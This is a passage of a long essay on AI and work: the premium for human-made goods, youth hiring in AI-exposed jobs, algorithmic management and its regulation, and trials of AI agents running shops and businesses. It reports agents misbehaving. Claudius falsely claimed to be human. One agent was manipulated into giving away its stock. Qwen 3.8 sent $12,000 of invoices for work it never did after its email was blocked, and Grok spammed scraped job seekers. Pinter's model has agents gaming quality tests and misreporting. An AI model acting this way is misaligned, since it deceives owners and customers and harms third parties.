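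Trammell replied in the comments that the rich have probably spent more on human performers ever since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share of income that goes to performers is still close to zero. So billionaires' purchases in 2026 are a poor guide to what everyone would buy after another century of inventions. This argument is strong for singers but weaker for teaching and nursing, which employ far more people than they used to.

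Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, and Imas uses this figure to show that relational work is not a niche. But most of these people have jobs because no machine can yet do the work, so the figure is weak evidence of how many patients would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot were just as good. Imas told Patel that his argument holds only if replacing the human makes the product less valuable in enough jobs, and that economists don't have the data to know whether it does.

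Jobs that machines could already do are better evidence. The player piano dates from 1895, but bars and hotels still hire pianists. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* counts more than 200,000 working musicians and composers in the United States, more than at any time since 1850. A reader pointed out that the population has grown faster, so there are about half as many musicians per head as in 1900. The essay's other main example is the 1.9 million waiters still working in the United States, although customers at some restaurant chains have been able to order and pay by tablet since 2013. But a tablet can't carry plates, so restaurants haven't really been able to do without waiters.

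### How much extra people pay

Most people say they would pay more for human work. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent said so about creative work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people act on this preference. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4, told half of them that ChatGPT had written it, and let the rest believe it was by the novelist Jason Brown. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

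Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it clearly lower than other readers did, especially for authenticity, but they offered almost exactly as much money and time to read the ending. Afterwards, 36.6 per cent of all the readers said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them, knowing that AI had written the story had made no real difference to what they offered.

Other experiments have found that the premium for human work depends on the setting. In one exercise, researchers at Columbia Business School found that people valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made. The human label raised a picture's value only when people saw it beside art labelled as AI-made. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints and found that being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but 21 per cent to that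 of an AI-made one. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) found that listeners liked AI-made songs better than human ones. They would pay less for a song once they knew AI had made it, though this was mainly true of pop listeners.

The largest recent test of actual payment found no premium for human work. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran three studies with 1,025 Americans. Some participants designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For comparison, a language model wrote one set of instructions for the same agent and could not test the result. Players then said how much they would pay to play a finished game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it started from.

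In the first study, players offered an average of 47 cents for games that AI had designed alone and 37 cents for those with a human designer. Games by 180 people in creative jobs also did worse than the AI's. Across the studies, the AI games led by 6.8 cents when players didn't know who had designed them and by 6.0 cents when they did. The difference between these leads was not significant. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer did not help the human-designed games either. The designers had expected their games to earn more than the AI's, and the professionals had expected to lead by 17 cents.

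These were one-minute games by strangers, and even the human designers used AI to write the code. People may care more about a musician they have followed for years. None of these experiments covered care or teaching, where Imas expects most of the jobs, so they are mainly evidence against a premium for human-made things people enjoy on a screen or a page.

Buyers who want human work need to be able to recognise it. In a test reported in *Creative destruction*, players gave the AI's games a 59.3 per cent chance of having been designed by a human, and the human-designed games 58.2 per cent. In an online quiz used in *Beauty Is Human* (2026), 11,123 people judged whether pictures were by humans or AI. The two most popular pictures were both AI-made, and people who loved an AI-made picture tended to think a human had made it. Without labels that buyers could trust, sellers could therefore charge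 the higher price of human work for machine work. This isn't a problem for in-person work such as bedside nursing, at least until robots can pass for people.

### Jobs for most people, or for a few stars?

Some human-intrinsic work, such as football or singing, can reach millions of customers at once, so more spending on it makes a few stars richer without creating many jobs. Trammell points out that a handful of top entertainers could keep the labour share well above zero while everyone else's wages dwindled as a fraction of GDP. By contrast, a carer or tutor can look after only a few people at a time, and a tailor makes a one-off suit for a single customer. Imas responds to the worry that not everyone can be an artist by arguing that most relational work needs no great talent. The worker only has to make the customer feel that a person made the product for them.

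For human services to employ most people, customers would have to spend a great deal of time with the workers. If half the population worked 35 hours a week in one-to-one services, every person, children included, would have to receive an average of 17.5 hours of paid attention a week. With classes of ten, the average would be 175 hours, more than there are in a week. Work done out of the customer's sight, such as sewing or rehearsing, would reduce these hours, as would a shorter working week. With the fifteen-hour week that Keynes imagined, each person would need to receive only 7.5 hours of one-to-one attention.

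Pay could hold up even if labour's share of income became tiny, as in Restrepo's model. Wages now make up about 60 per cent of American income. If the economy grew a hundredfold and wages for work valued because humans do it made up 0.6 per cent of income, the share that arts and recreation wages have today, workers as a group would earn as much as they do now. But stars could take most of that pay, and customers would need income from sources other than wages.

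## What has AI done to jobs and working conditions so far?

By late 2026, AI could do a good deal of office work but very little physical work. AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robots weld cars, carry shelves around warehouses and drive taxis in some cities, but none can yet reliably do the varied work of a plumber or a care assistant.

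Most firms have tried generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, but fewer rely on it. Genre and Parpais (2026), of France's central bank, report on a spring survey of about 7,000 French firms. Two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and 31 per cent of the users said they had already seen productivity gains. In Canada, Friesen (2026) reports in *StatCan’s first AI workforce survey* that a quarter of the people who used generative AI applied it to almost none of their tasks, and 56 per cent of non-users said it did not apply to their jobs.

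The French firms expected bigger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. But Genre and Parpais also found that the firms did not expect their own selling prices to fall significantly. This is a problem for the claim, because cheaper goods are one of the main ways automation could help people who have lost their wages.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

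The most detailed evidence on employment comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed they were to AI, meaning how far a language model could in principle take over their tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, and construction is not.

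They found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4 per cent.

Between 2022 and 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

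Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in occupations exposed to AI as elsewhere. Young people who can't find a first job get no redundancy pay, and in many countries no unemployment benefit either.

The researchers also used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to see how people use AI in each occupation. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to the model, and held steady or rose where they mostly worked alongside it. One explanation is that AI is good at what people learn from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what they learn on the job. Basic pay hardly changed in either kind of occupation, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

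The 19 per cent figure is a comparison and does not measure what AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons for caution, one of which is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons, such as schooling that the pandemic disrupted. When the researchers compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young people's employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved that gap to 9 points. They say this correction may go too far, because AI could be affecting jobs by replacing book learning.

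Some of the decline in jobs exposed to AI only reversed a pandemic boom in 2020, when office staff could work from home. But by November 2022, the most exposed jobs were back to roughly their 2018–19 position relative to the least exposed, and the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

The most serious doubt is probably about the sample, which contains too many large firms and leaves out any that closed, because it follows the same firms throughout. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national household survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs has probably suffered, but the effect may be well below 19 per cent.

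### Evidence from other countries

Studies elsewhere mostly find the same pattern of weaker hiring without more dismissals. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Contract terminations had also fallen, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

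Comparing firms in this way can also mislead. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a growing firm with money to spend may be more likely to do so. Its growth could hide the loss of jobs that the software replaced. A firm that uses no AI may also lose customers to one that does, and cut jobs as a result. The comparison would count those cuts among the non-users, even though AI contributed to them.

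The Bank of Canada also found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting into jobs highly exposed to AI, while people already in those jobs were not losing or leaving them any faster than other workers. An Irish government report, which Gizmodo quotes, concluded that adjustments to AI "have occurred mainly through changes in hiring and entry".

Statistics Canada is more sceptical. Its researchers used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people left jobs, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds did fall, but it fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4 to 3.3 per cent) than in the jobs AI could most easily take over (from 3.2 to 3 per cent), which is the opposite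 of the American pattern. In coding jobs the rate fell further, from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

The Canadian age group is much wider than the American one, which may explain part of the difference. Tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth also affected Canada's labour market over the same years, and the study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi said it was hard to separate AI's effect from other factors. A general slump makes it easy to overstate AI's effect, but it could also hide a real one. The researchers judged recent hiring partly by whether it lay within its historical range, and a slow decline could stay within that range for years.

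### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The figures most often reported in the news come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed staff find new work and counts the job cuts that employers announce. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives a total of 692,510 cuts for the first eleven months of 2026, down 41 per cent on the year before. But employers blamed AI for 142,393 of these cuts, a fifth of the total and 160 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site CFi.CN.

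The count records whatever reason the employer gave. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that nobody independently checks what drove each cut. A company that lays people off because sales are poor, or because it hired too many in 2021, has a motive to say that it's becoming more efficient. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, reported in June 2026 that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Other employers may avoid mentioning AI because replacing staff with software is unpopular.

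The monthly figures also change more abruptly than the technology does. Employers blamed AI for about 16,000 cuts a month from January to July, an average of under 3,000 a month from August to October, and 20,992 in November. Much of the November jump probably came from Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods maker based in Ohio, which said that month that it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. The planned cuts were all counted at once, although the jobs may disappear over several years.

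November's cuts may still matter because of who announced them. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI (quoted in Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). But the numbers are small relative to ordinary layoffs. American employers have recently laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the AI-related cuts announced in a year come to less than 1 per cent of the total over the same period. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October. If AI mostly reduces hiring, though, a count of layoffs will miss most of its effect, because companies don't announce the graduates they don't hire.

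### The labour share and Benanav's explanation

If machines were replacing workers across the whole economy, labour's share of output should fall, and in the United States it has. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent in the non-farm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

The fall in the labour share is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks. The share stood above 60 per cent for most of the second half of the twentieth century, and most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed. The bureau also has to estimate how much of self-employed people's earnings is pay for their work. It measures output before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Software and computer chips need replacing sooner than buildings, so a firm that spends more on them can have a lower labour share without its owners getting richer.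 Large firms that can overcharge customers would also lower the share, whether or not they automated anything.

Workers were already in a weak position before generative AI because demand for their labour was low. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the economic historian Aaron Benanav argues that this low demand comes mainly from slow economic growth, not fast technical change. In his account, the world's factories have been able to make more than they can profitably sell since the 1970s, so firms invest less and output grows slowly. Service industries, he argues, have not made up for the loss of industrial growth because their productivity rises more slowly.

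The argument assumes that employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus that of productivity, meaning output per worker. If output grows by 5 per cent a year and productivity by 4, employment grows by 1 per cent. If output growth then falls to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 2, employment shrinks by 1 per cent. Someone who looked only at the job losses might blame machines, even though productivity is growing half as fast as before and the jobs are disappearing because output growth has slowed even more.

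Benanav's main evidence is that productivity growth in rich countries slowed over these decades, when a wave of automation should have sped it up. He also thinks the result is usually bad jobs rather than mass unemployment. Most people cannot afford to stay out of work for long, so they take whatever is available, with worse pay or too few hours.

I think this works better as an explanation of the past than as a forecast.

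American productivity figures were better in 2024 and 2025 than in the 2010s, and Benanav's argument doesn't rule out AI replacing workers in the future. It does mean that poor wages and scarce jobs today don't prove that full automation has begun. Benanav also disputes the idea that abundance is a level of technology that a society eventually reaches. He thinks it depends on people deciding to guarantee one another the things they need, which they could do with far less automation.

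### When software is the boss

So far, AI has changed how workers are managed more visibly than it has changed how many people have jobs. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. Much of this software is simpler than a chatbot, and its use was common years before ChatGPT.

In a large warehouse, a handheld scanner directs a worker to a shelf, and software times how long the worker takes to scan the next item. The software compares the worker's pace with a target and adds up the gaps between scans. In a ride-hailing app, software picks a driver for each trip and proposes a fare, which the driver has a few seconds to accept. Passengers rate the driver out of five, and a driver whose average drops too low can lose access to the app.

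Dismissal can be nearly automatic. In 2019 the technology site The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described a system at a Baltimore warehouse that generated warnings and terminations over productivity without input from supervisors, although supervisors could override it. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for low productivity in a little over a year.

These tools have spread well beyond warehouses and taxis. The OECD, a research body of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms for *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). In the United States, 90 per cent of the firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries surveyed and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures include basic rota software and come from managers, who may see the tools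 more favourably than their staff do. Even so, more than a quarter of the managers worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a bad decision, and about as many said they could not easily follow the software's logic.

Data from Uber drivers in Britain provide good evidence on pay. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers who had requested their own data from Uber. After Uber introduced a system in 2023 that varies fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip, average hourly earnings before costs fell from about £22 to £19, adjusted for inflation, and Uber's typical cut rose from 25 to 29 per cent. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work. The drivers volunteered for the study, so they may not be typical, and Uber disputed the findings.

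The evidence on injuries is more mixed. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had about 40 per cent fewer serious injuries and 77 per cent more minor ones, likely because the robots take over walking and heavy lifting while the remaining workers repeat the same few movements at a faster pace. A US Senate committee's majority staff reported in December 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that the company's own studies had linked injuries to the speed of work. Amazon rejected the report as inaccurate.

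Electronic monitoring seems to raise workers' stress a little without improving their performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples of workers and found that monitoring was associated with slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction (correlations of about 0.1), and had almost no relationship with performance. These averages cover everything from call recording to constant tracking, and the harsher systems could be a good deal worse.

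Software can also give people more freedom than a supervisor would. Wood and colleagues (2019), in *Good Gig, Bad Gig*, interviewed 107 people in Africa and Asia who did online work through platforms, and surveyed 679. Many valued choosing their own tasks and hours. But they needed good ratings to get the next job, and competition pushed some into working through the night for low pay, even though nobody ordered them to.

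This is a problem for the claim's fourth step, that conflict ends once AI runs the firm. In warehouses and ride-hailing, software took over much of the supervisor's job, but firms still needed workers. Quarrels over pay, speed and breaks continued, and workers who complained could now find that the local manager could not change the target.

Workers and employers now also disagree about what data an employer may collect, whether staff can see how software calculates their pay, and whether a human has to review a dismissal. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber in a case brought by drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud. The court found that human involvement in most of those decisions had been little more than symbolic.

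### Laws on algorithmic management

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, deals with several of these disputes. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. If the facts suggest that a platform controls its workers, the law presumes that they are employees, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Employees are entitled to protections such as a minimum wage and paid holiday, which self-employed drivers usually lack.

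The directive also limits how platforms use software to manage workers. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while workers are off duty, or try to predict whether they will join a union. They must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review. Platforms must also assess the risks these systems pose to workers' health, and may not use any that put undue pressure on workers.

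Its main gap is that most of these rules apply only to platforms. A warehouse worker who uses a scanner in an ordinary job has the same problem as a courier who uses an app, but would have to rely on general employment and data protection law.

In the United States, the rules come mostly from the states, and some apply specifically to warehouses. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and has banned quotas that stop people taking breaks or using the toilet. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions.

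California's legislature tried to go further in 2025 with the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying its restrictions were too broad.

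## Can AI run a company?

Warehouse scanners and ride-hailing apps took over only the supervising part of a manager's job, but the claim's third step requires AI to do the rest too. Suppose the bakery grows into a chain of twenty shops and the owner hires a manager to run it. The manager finds out which loaves sell and what flour costs. She decides what to bake and where to open the next shop, and sends flour and bakers where and when they are needed. She also checks the bakers' work, motivates them to do it well, and answers to the owner if the chain loses money.

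AI probably changes managers' information work most, because it can read every till receipt, supplier's email and customer complaint, which no manager has time to do. Coordination is largely forecasts, schedules and messages, so AI can do much of that too.

Software can learn more from some business decisions than from others. A retail chain sets the price of a loaf many times a year and sees the effect within days, which gives software plenty to learn from. The chain rarely opens a shop in a new city, and it may take years to find out whether that was wise. A reader commenting on *Looking back from 2041*, an essay that imagines the history of automated companies, similarly thought that managing project timelines was very different from setting strategy. The reader also thought that small firms that couldn't afford a project manager would accept an automated one that wasn't as good.

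Managers have to motivate staff because staff have aims of their own, so this task would shrink as machines took over their work. Someone would still have to answer for the results. A human manager knows that the owner can dismiss her, withhold her bonus or sue her if she does badly. An owner can also switch an AI manager off, but the AI has no salary or savings to lose.

### Patel's fully automated firm

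Dwarkesh Patel makes one of the boldest cases for AI management in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and argues that its biggest advantage would be that, as software, it can be copied. Today a company can't hire an exact duplicate of an outstanding engineer. If the engineer were an AI, the company could run a million copies with the same skills and judgement and pay only for the compute. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and put the copies on a thousand projects.

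Patel's main example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees and relies on filtered reports. He imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI Pichai, which would review every change to the code, answer every customer and handle every negotiation. The copies would pass what they learned back to a central AI, which would absorb it and send out new copies, whereas people need years to teach one another what they know.

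The central AI would use a great deal of compute because its decisions matter most. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on having this AI simulate different strategies before choosing one. He writes that the company's employees would have no principal-agent problem because a single mind would direct the whole company.

Patel says he is only 25 per cent sure that firms will work roughly like this. But he is writing about AI that matches people at everything, so the mistakes of today's models don't refute him.

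### The owner's problem with an AI manager

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims rather than their own. It arises at every level of a large company: staff slack off, department heads fight for bigger budgets, and chief executives buy other firms partly because running a bigger company pays better. Copies of one AI might have few such conflicts with one another, but they would not necessarily serve the shareholders' aims. Patel concedes this in a footnote, where he expects an "intensified principal-agent problem" between AI with full knowledge of the company and shareholders with almost none.

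An AI manager might pursue the wrong aim because the owner's instructions or measures didn't fully capture what she wanted. If the owner of the bakeries judged it by how little bread they wasted, it could bake too few loaves and turn customers away. It might also report successes it hadn't achieved, or accept a bad deal from a supplier with a convincing story.

Owners could test an AI manager on thousands of invented situations before trusting it with money, keep a record of every message it sent, and replace it overnight. They can't do most of that with a human executive. But owners couldn't read millions of messages themselves, so they would probably need another AI to check them. If the checker were a copy of the manager, it could easily miss the same things. If the same AI ran every department, it could also make the same mistake in all of them at once.

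### Would market prices keep AI managers in line?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which every owner gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as getting software to pass a quality test without fixing it. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. She then hires people to work with whatever useful AI work the agent provides.

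Price changes partly limit how much capacity the agent diverts. If agents everywhere divert more, firms produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. With useful AI work scarcer and labour cheaper, each remaining unit of that work adds more profit. Because the agent also cares about profit, it has more reason not to divert that unit.

Shared risk weakens this restraint. Diversion at one firm can harm others, for example when an agent breaks into systems outside its company. Pinter therefore assumes that the chance of an economy-wide loss rises with the total amount of diversion. Such a loss would destroy part of firms' income but not affect the agents' scores. The more likely such a loss is, the less an agent gives up by neglecting useful work.

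With some parameter values, the same economy can end up in a good state or a bad one. In Pinter's illustration, a loss would destroy 99 per cent of output. In the good state, agents divert about 3 per cent of capacity, and the model's formula gives a roughly 14 per cent chance of a loss. In the bad state, they divert about 87 per cent and a loss is almost certain. Each agent's choice in the bad state makes sense given what the others are doing, because there's little point in earning profits that firms are about to lose.

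Pinter chose these numbers to show that both states are possible, not to estimate how likely they are. When leading AI models were asked for realistic values, their central answers produced a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured these quantities and the models were in effect judging systems like themselves.

The extensions of the model matter more for a firm like Patel's. A single AI that controlled many firms would take into account that diversion lowers their wage bill but exposes them all to a common loss, so central control could make diversion better or worse. If all owners spent more on checking their agents, people would not necessarily be better off, because the extra useful work would push up wages and make further useful work less profitable. But it can help if all firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to checking.

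Full automation would remove part of the restraint, because falling wages can't restrain an agent in a firm that has no employees. But useful AI work would still become more valuable as it got scarcer, as long as each extra unit added less than the one before.

### Vending machines

Andon Labs, an AI safety company in San Francisco, has run the longest series of practical tests. The first, Vending-Bench, simulates a year of running a vending machine business with a language model in charge. Models performed very badly in late 2024. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), one tried to contact the FBI about a supposed hack of its bank account. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

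Anthropic's *Project Vend* moved the test into the company's office in 2025. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, looked for products online, set prices and chatted with customers. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius found suppliers quickly, but it lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a $15 six-pack of soft drinks, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts but brought them back within days. It also spent a night and a morning claiming to be a person, and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer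 and a red tie.

Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please. If so, its training had led Claudius to behave in a way a shop owner wouldn't want.

For the next phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set its targets. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80 per cent, giveaways halved and the business became profitable. But Cash still approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused, and the agents also debated "eternal transcendence". Both ran on Claude models, so Cash may have had the same weakness as Claudius.

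Wall Street Journal reporters easily exploited that weakness in a similar vending agent, manipulating it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). By the end of 2025, though, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit.

More capable models may instead be too aggressive. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Andon Labs found Claude Mythos "substantially more aggressive" in its business practices than Anthropic's earlier models. Owners might like this at first, but it could get them sued.

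### AI managers with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses in which AI manages people. One is a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and opening hours, set the prices, hired the staff and watched the shop through security cameras. Human attendants greeted customers and restocked the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

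The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna paid one worker $24 an hour and two others $22, with no benefits. Luna said the better-paid worker had more experience. The shop had lost $13,000 by late April.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna's first dismissal, in August, of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs then asked it to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

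Luna was therefore a softer boss than many people would expect, but also less independent. Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop, guarantees their pay, and stepped in when the agent did nothing. The trial shows what AI can do under supervision, but provides little evidence of how staff would fare if nobody could overrule it.

The other business is a café in Stockholm. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and does nearly everything except make and serve the coffee. By early May the café had taken more than $5,700 since opening and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5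 kilos of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

Both businesses were still losing money in September, partly because of rent and wages. Many new shops and cafés with human managers also lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs has no human-run shop to compare with its own. The eggs are better evidence than the losses, because an AI manager missed something obvious to anyone standing in the kitchen.

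### Businesses that AI starts from scratch

The newest trials give AI money and let it choose the business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses, which opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The models could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and they had to deliver orders within 24 hours.

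All fifteen businesses lost money. The table combines Andon Labs' results with figures from Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026).

| Model | Average loss per business | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. Andon Labs said it had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." That was correct for profit over three days, but an owner who wanted to build a business would have been unhappy with it.

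Claude's results are more promising than its second place suggests. It turned 1.7 per cent of advert clicks into sales, against about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, with the same spending and average sale, its revenue would have been about $1,640. It spent about $1,710 in total, so it would almost have broken even. This estimate leaves out the cost of any extra orders and of the compute, which Andon Labs did not publish. Andon Labs concluded that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Three days is also a very short time for any new business to cover its costs.

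With looser rules, models behaved much worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They made nothing. When its providers blocked it for sending too many emails, Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The organisers cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Another model chose to do nothing for over 40 hours. The seven models cost the organisers about $2,800 in computing and $360 in other spending.

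The same group had earlier asked GPT-5.6 Sol to grow an existing phone app for 24 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the model made several useful changes to the software, but gained five users, earned no new revenue and lost $447. The model had less trouble building the product than reaching customers, and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach them.

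The businesses in these trials were all tiny. Patel expects the biggest gains in large companies, where sharing information is hardest, but nobody has yet published a comparable trial of AI running a company at that scale.

### Companies that are cutting managers

Large companies have been removing layers of management, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 cuts to its office jobs. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told staff that AI was letting companies innovate much faster and that Amazon needed fewer layers. Days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed the layers that had built up as the company grew.

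Google removed more than a third of its managers of very small teams in the year to August 2025, and many stayed on in jobs without staff to manage. Companies carried out ordinary reorganisations like this long before generative AI.

The payments company Block linked its job cuts to AI most strongly. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, and said that AI tools together with "smaller and flatter teams" had changed how to run a company. But Block had more than tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2022, so it may have been overstaffed regardless of AI. None of these companies has handed overall control to AI. They have fewer managers, who use more software and often have more people reporting to them.

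### What the law still asks of people

Many countries require companies to have human directors. Every British company needs at least one. In Delaware, where most big American companies register, every director of a corporation must be human. An AI can advise a board or draft all its decisions, but it can't legally be a member.

Directors in Britain must also use independent judgement and reasonable care, and they can't escape these duties by delegating. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses of more than £800 million. Courts later barred several of its directors from running companies, on the principle that directors who delegate a task must still supervise how it gets done. A board whose AI manager had been misreporting results would be in a similar position.

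The company is also responsible to its customers for what its software tells them. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a bereavement fare, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

But a company normally pays its liabilities only out of its own assets, and its shareholders lose no more than they invested. Victims of an AI-run company with little money might get nothing, and there might be no executive to prosecute.

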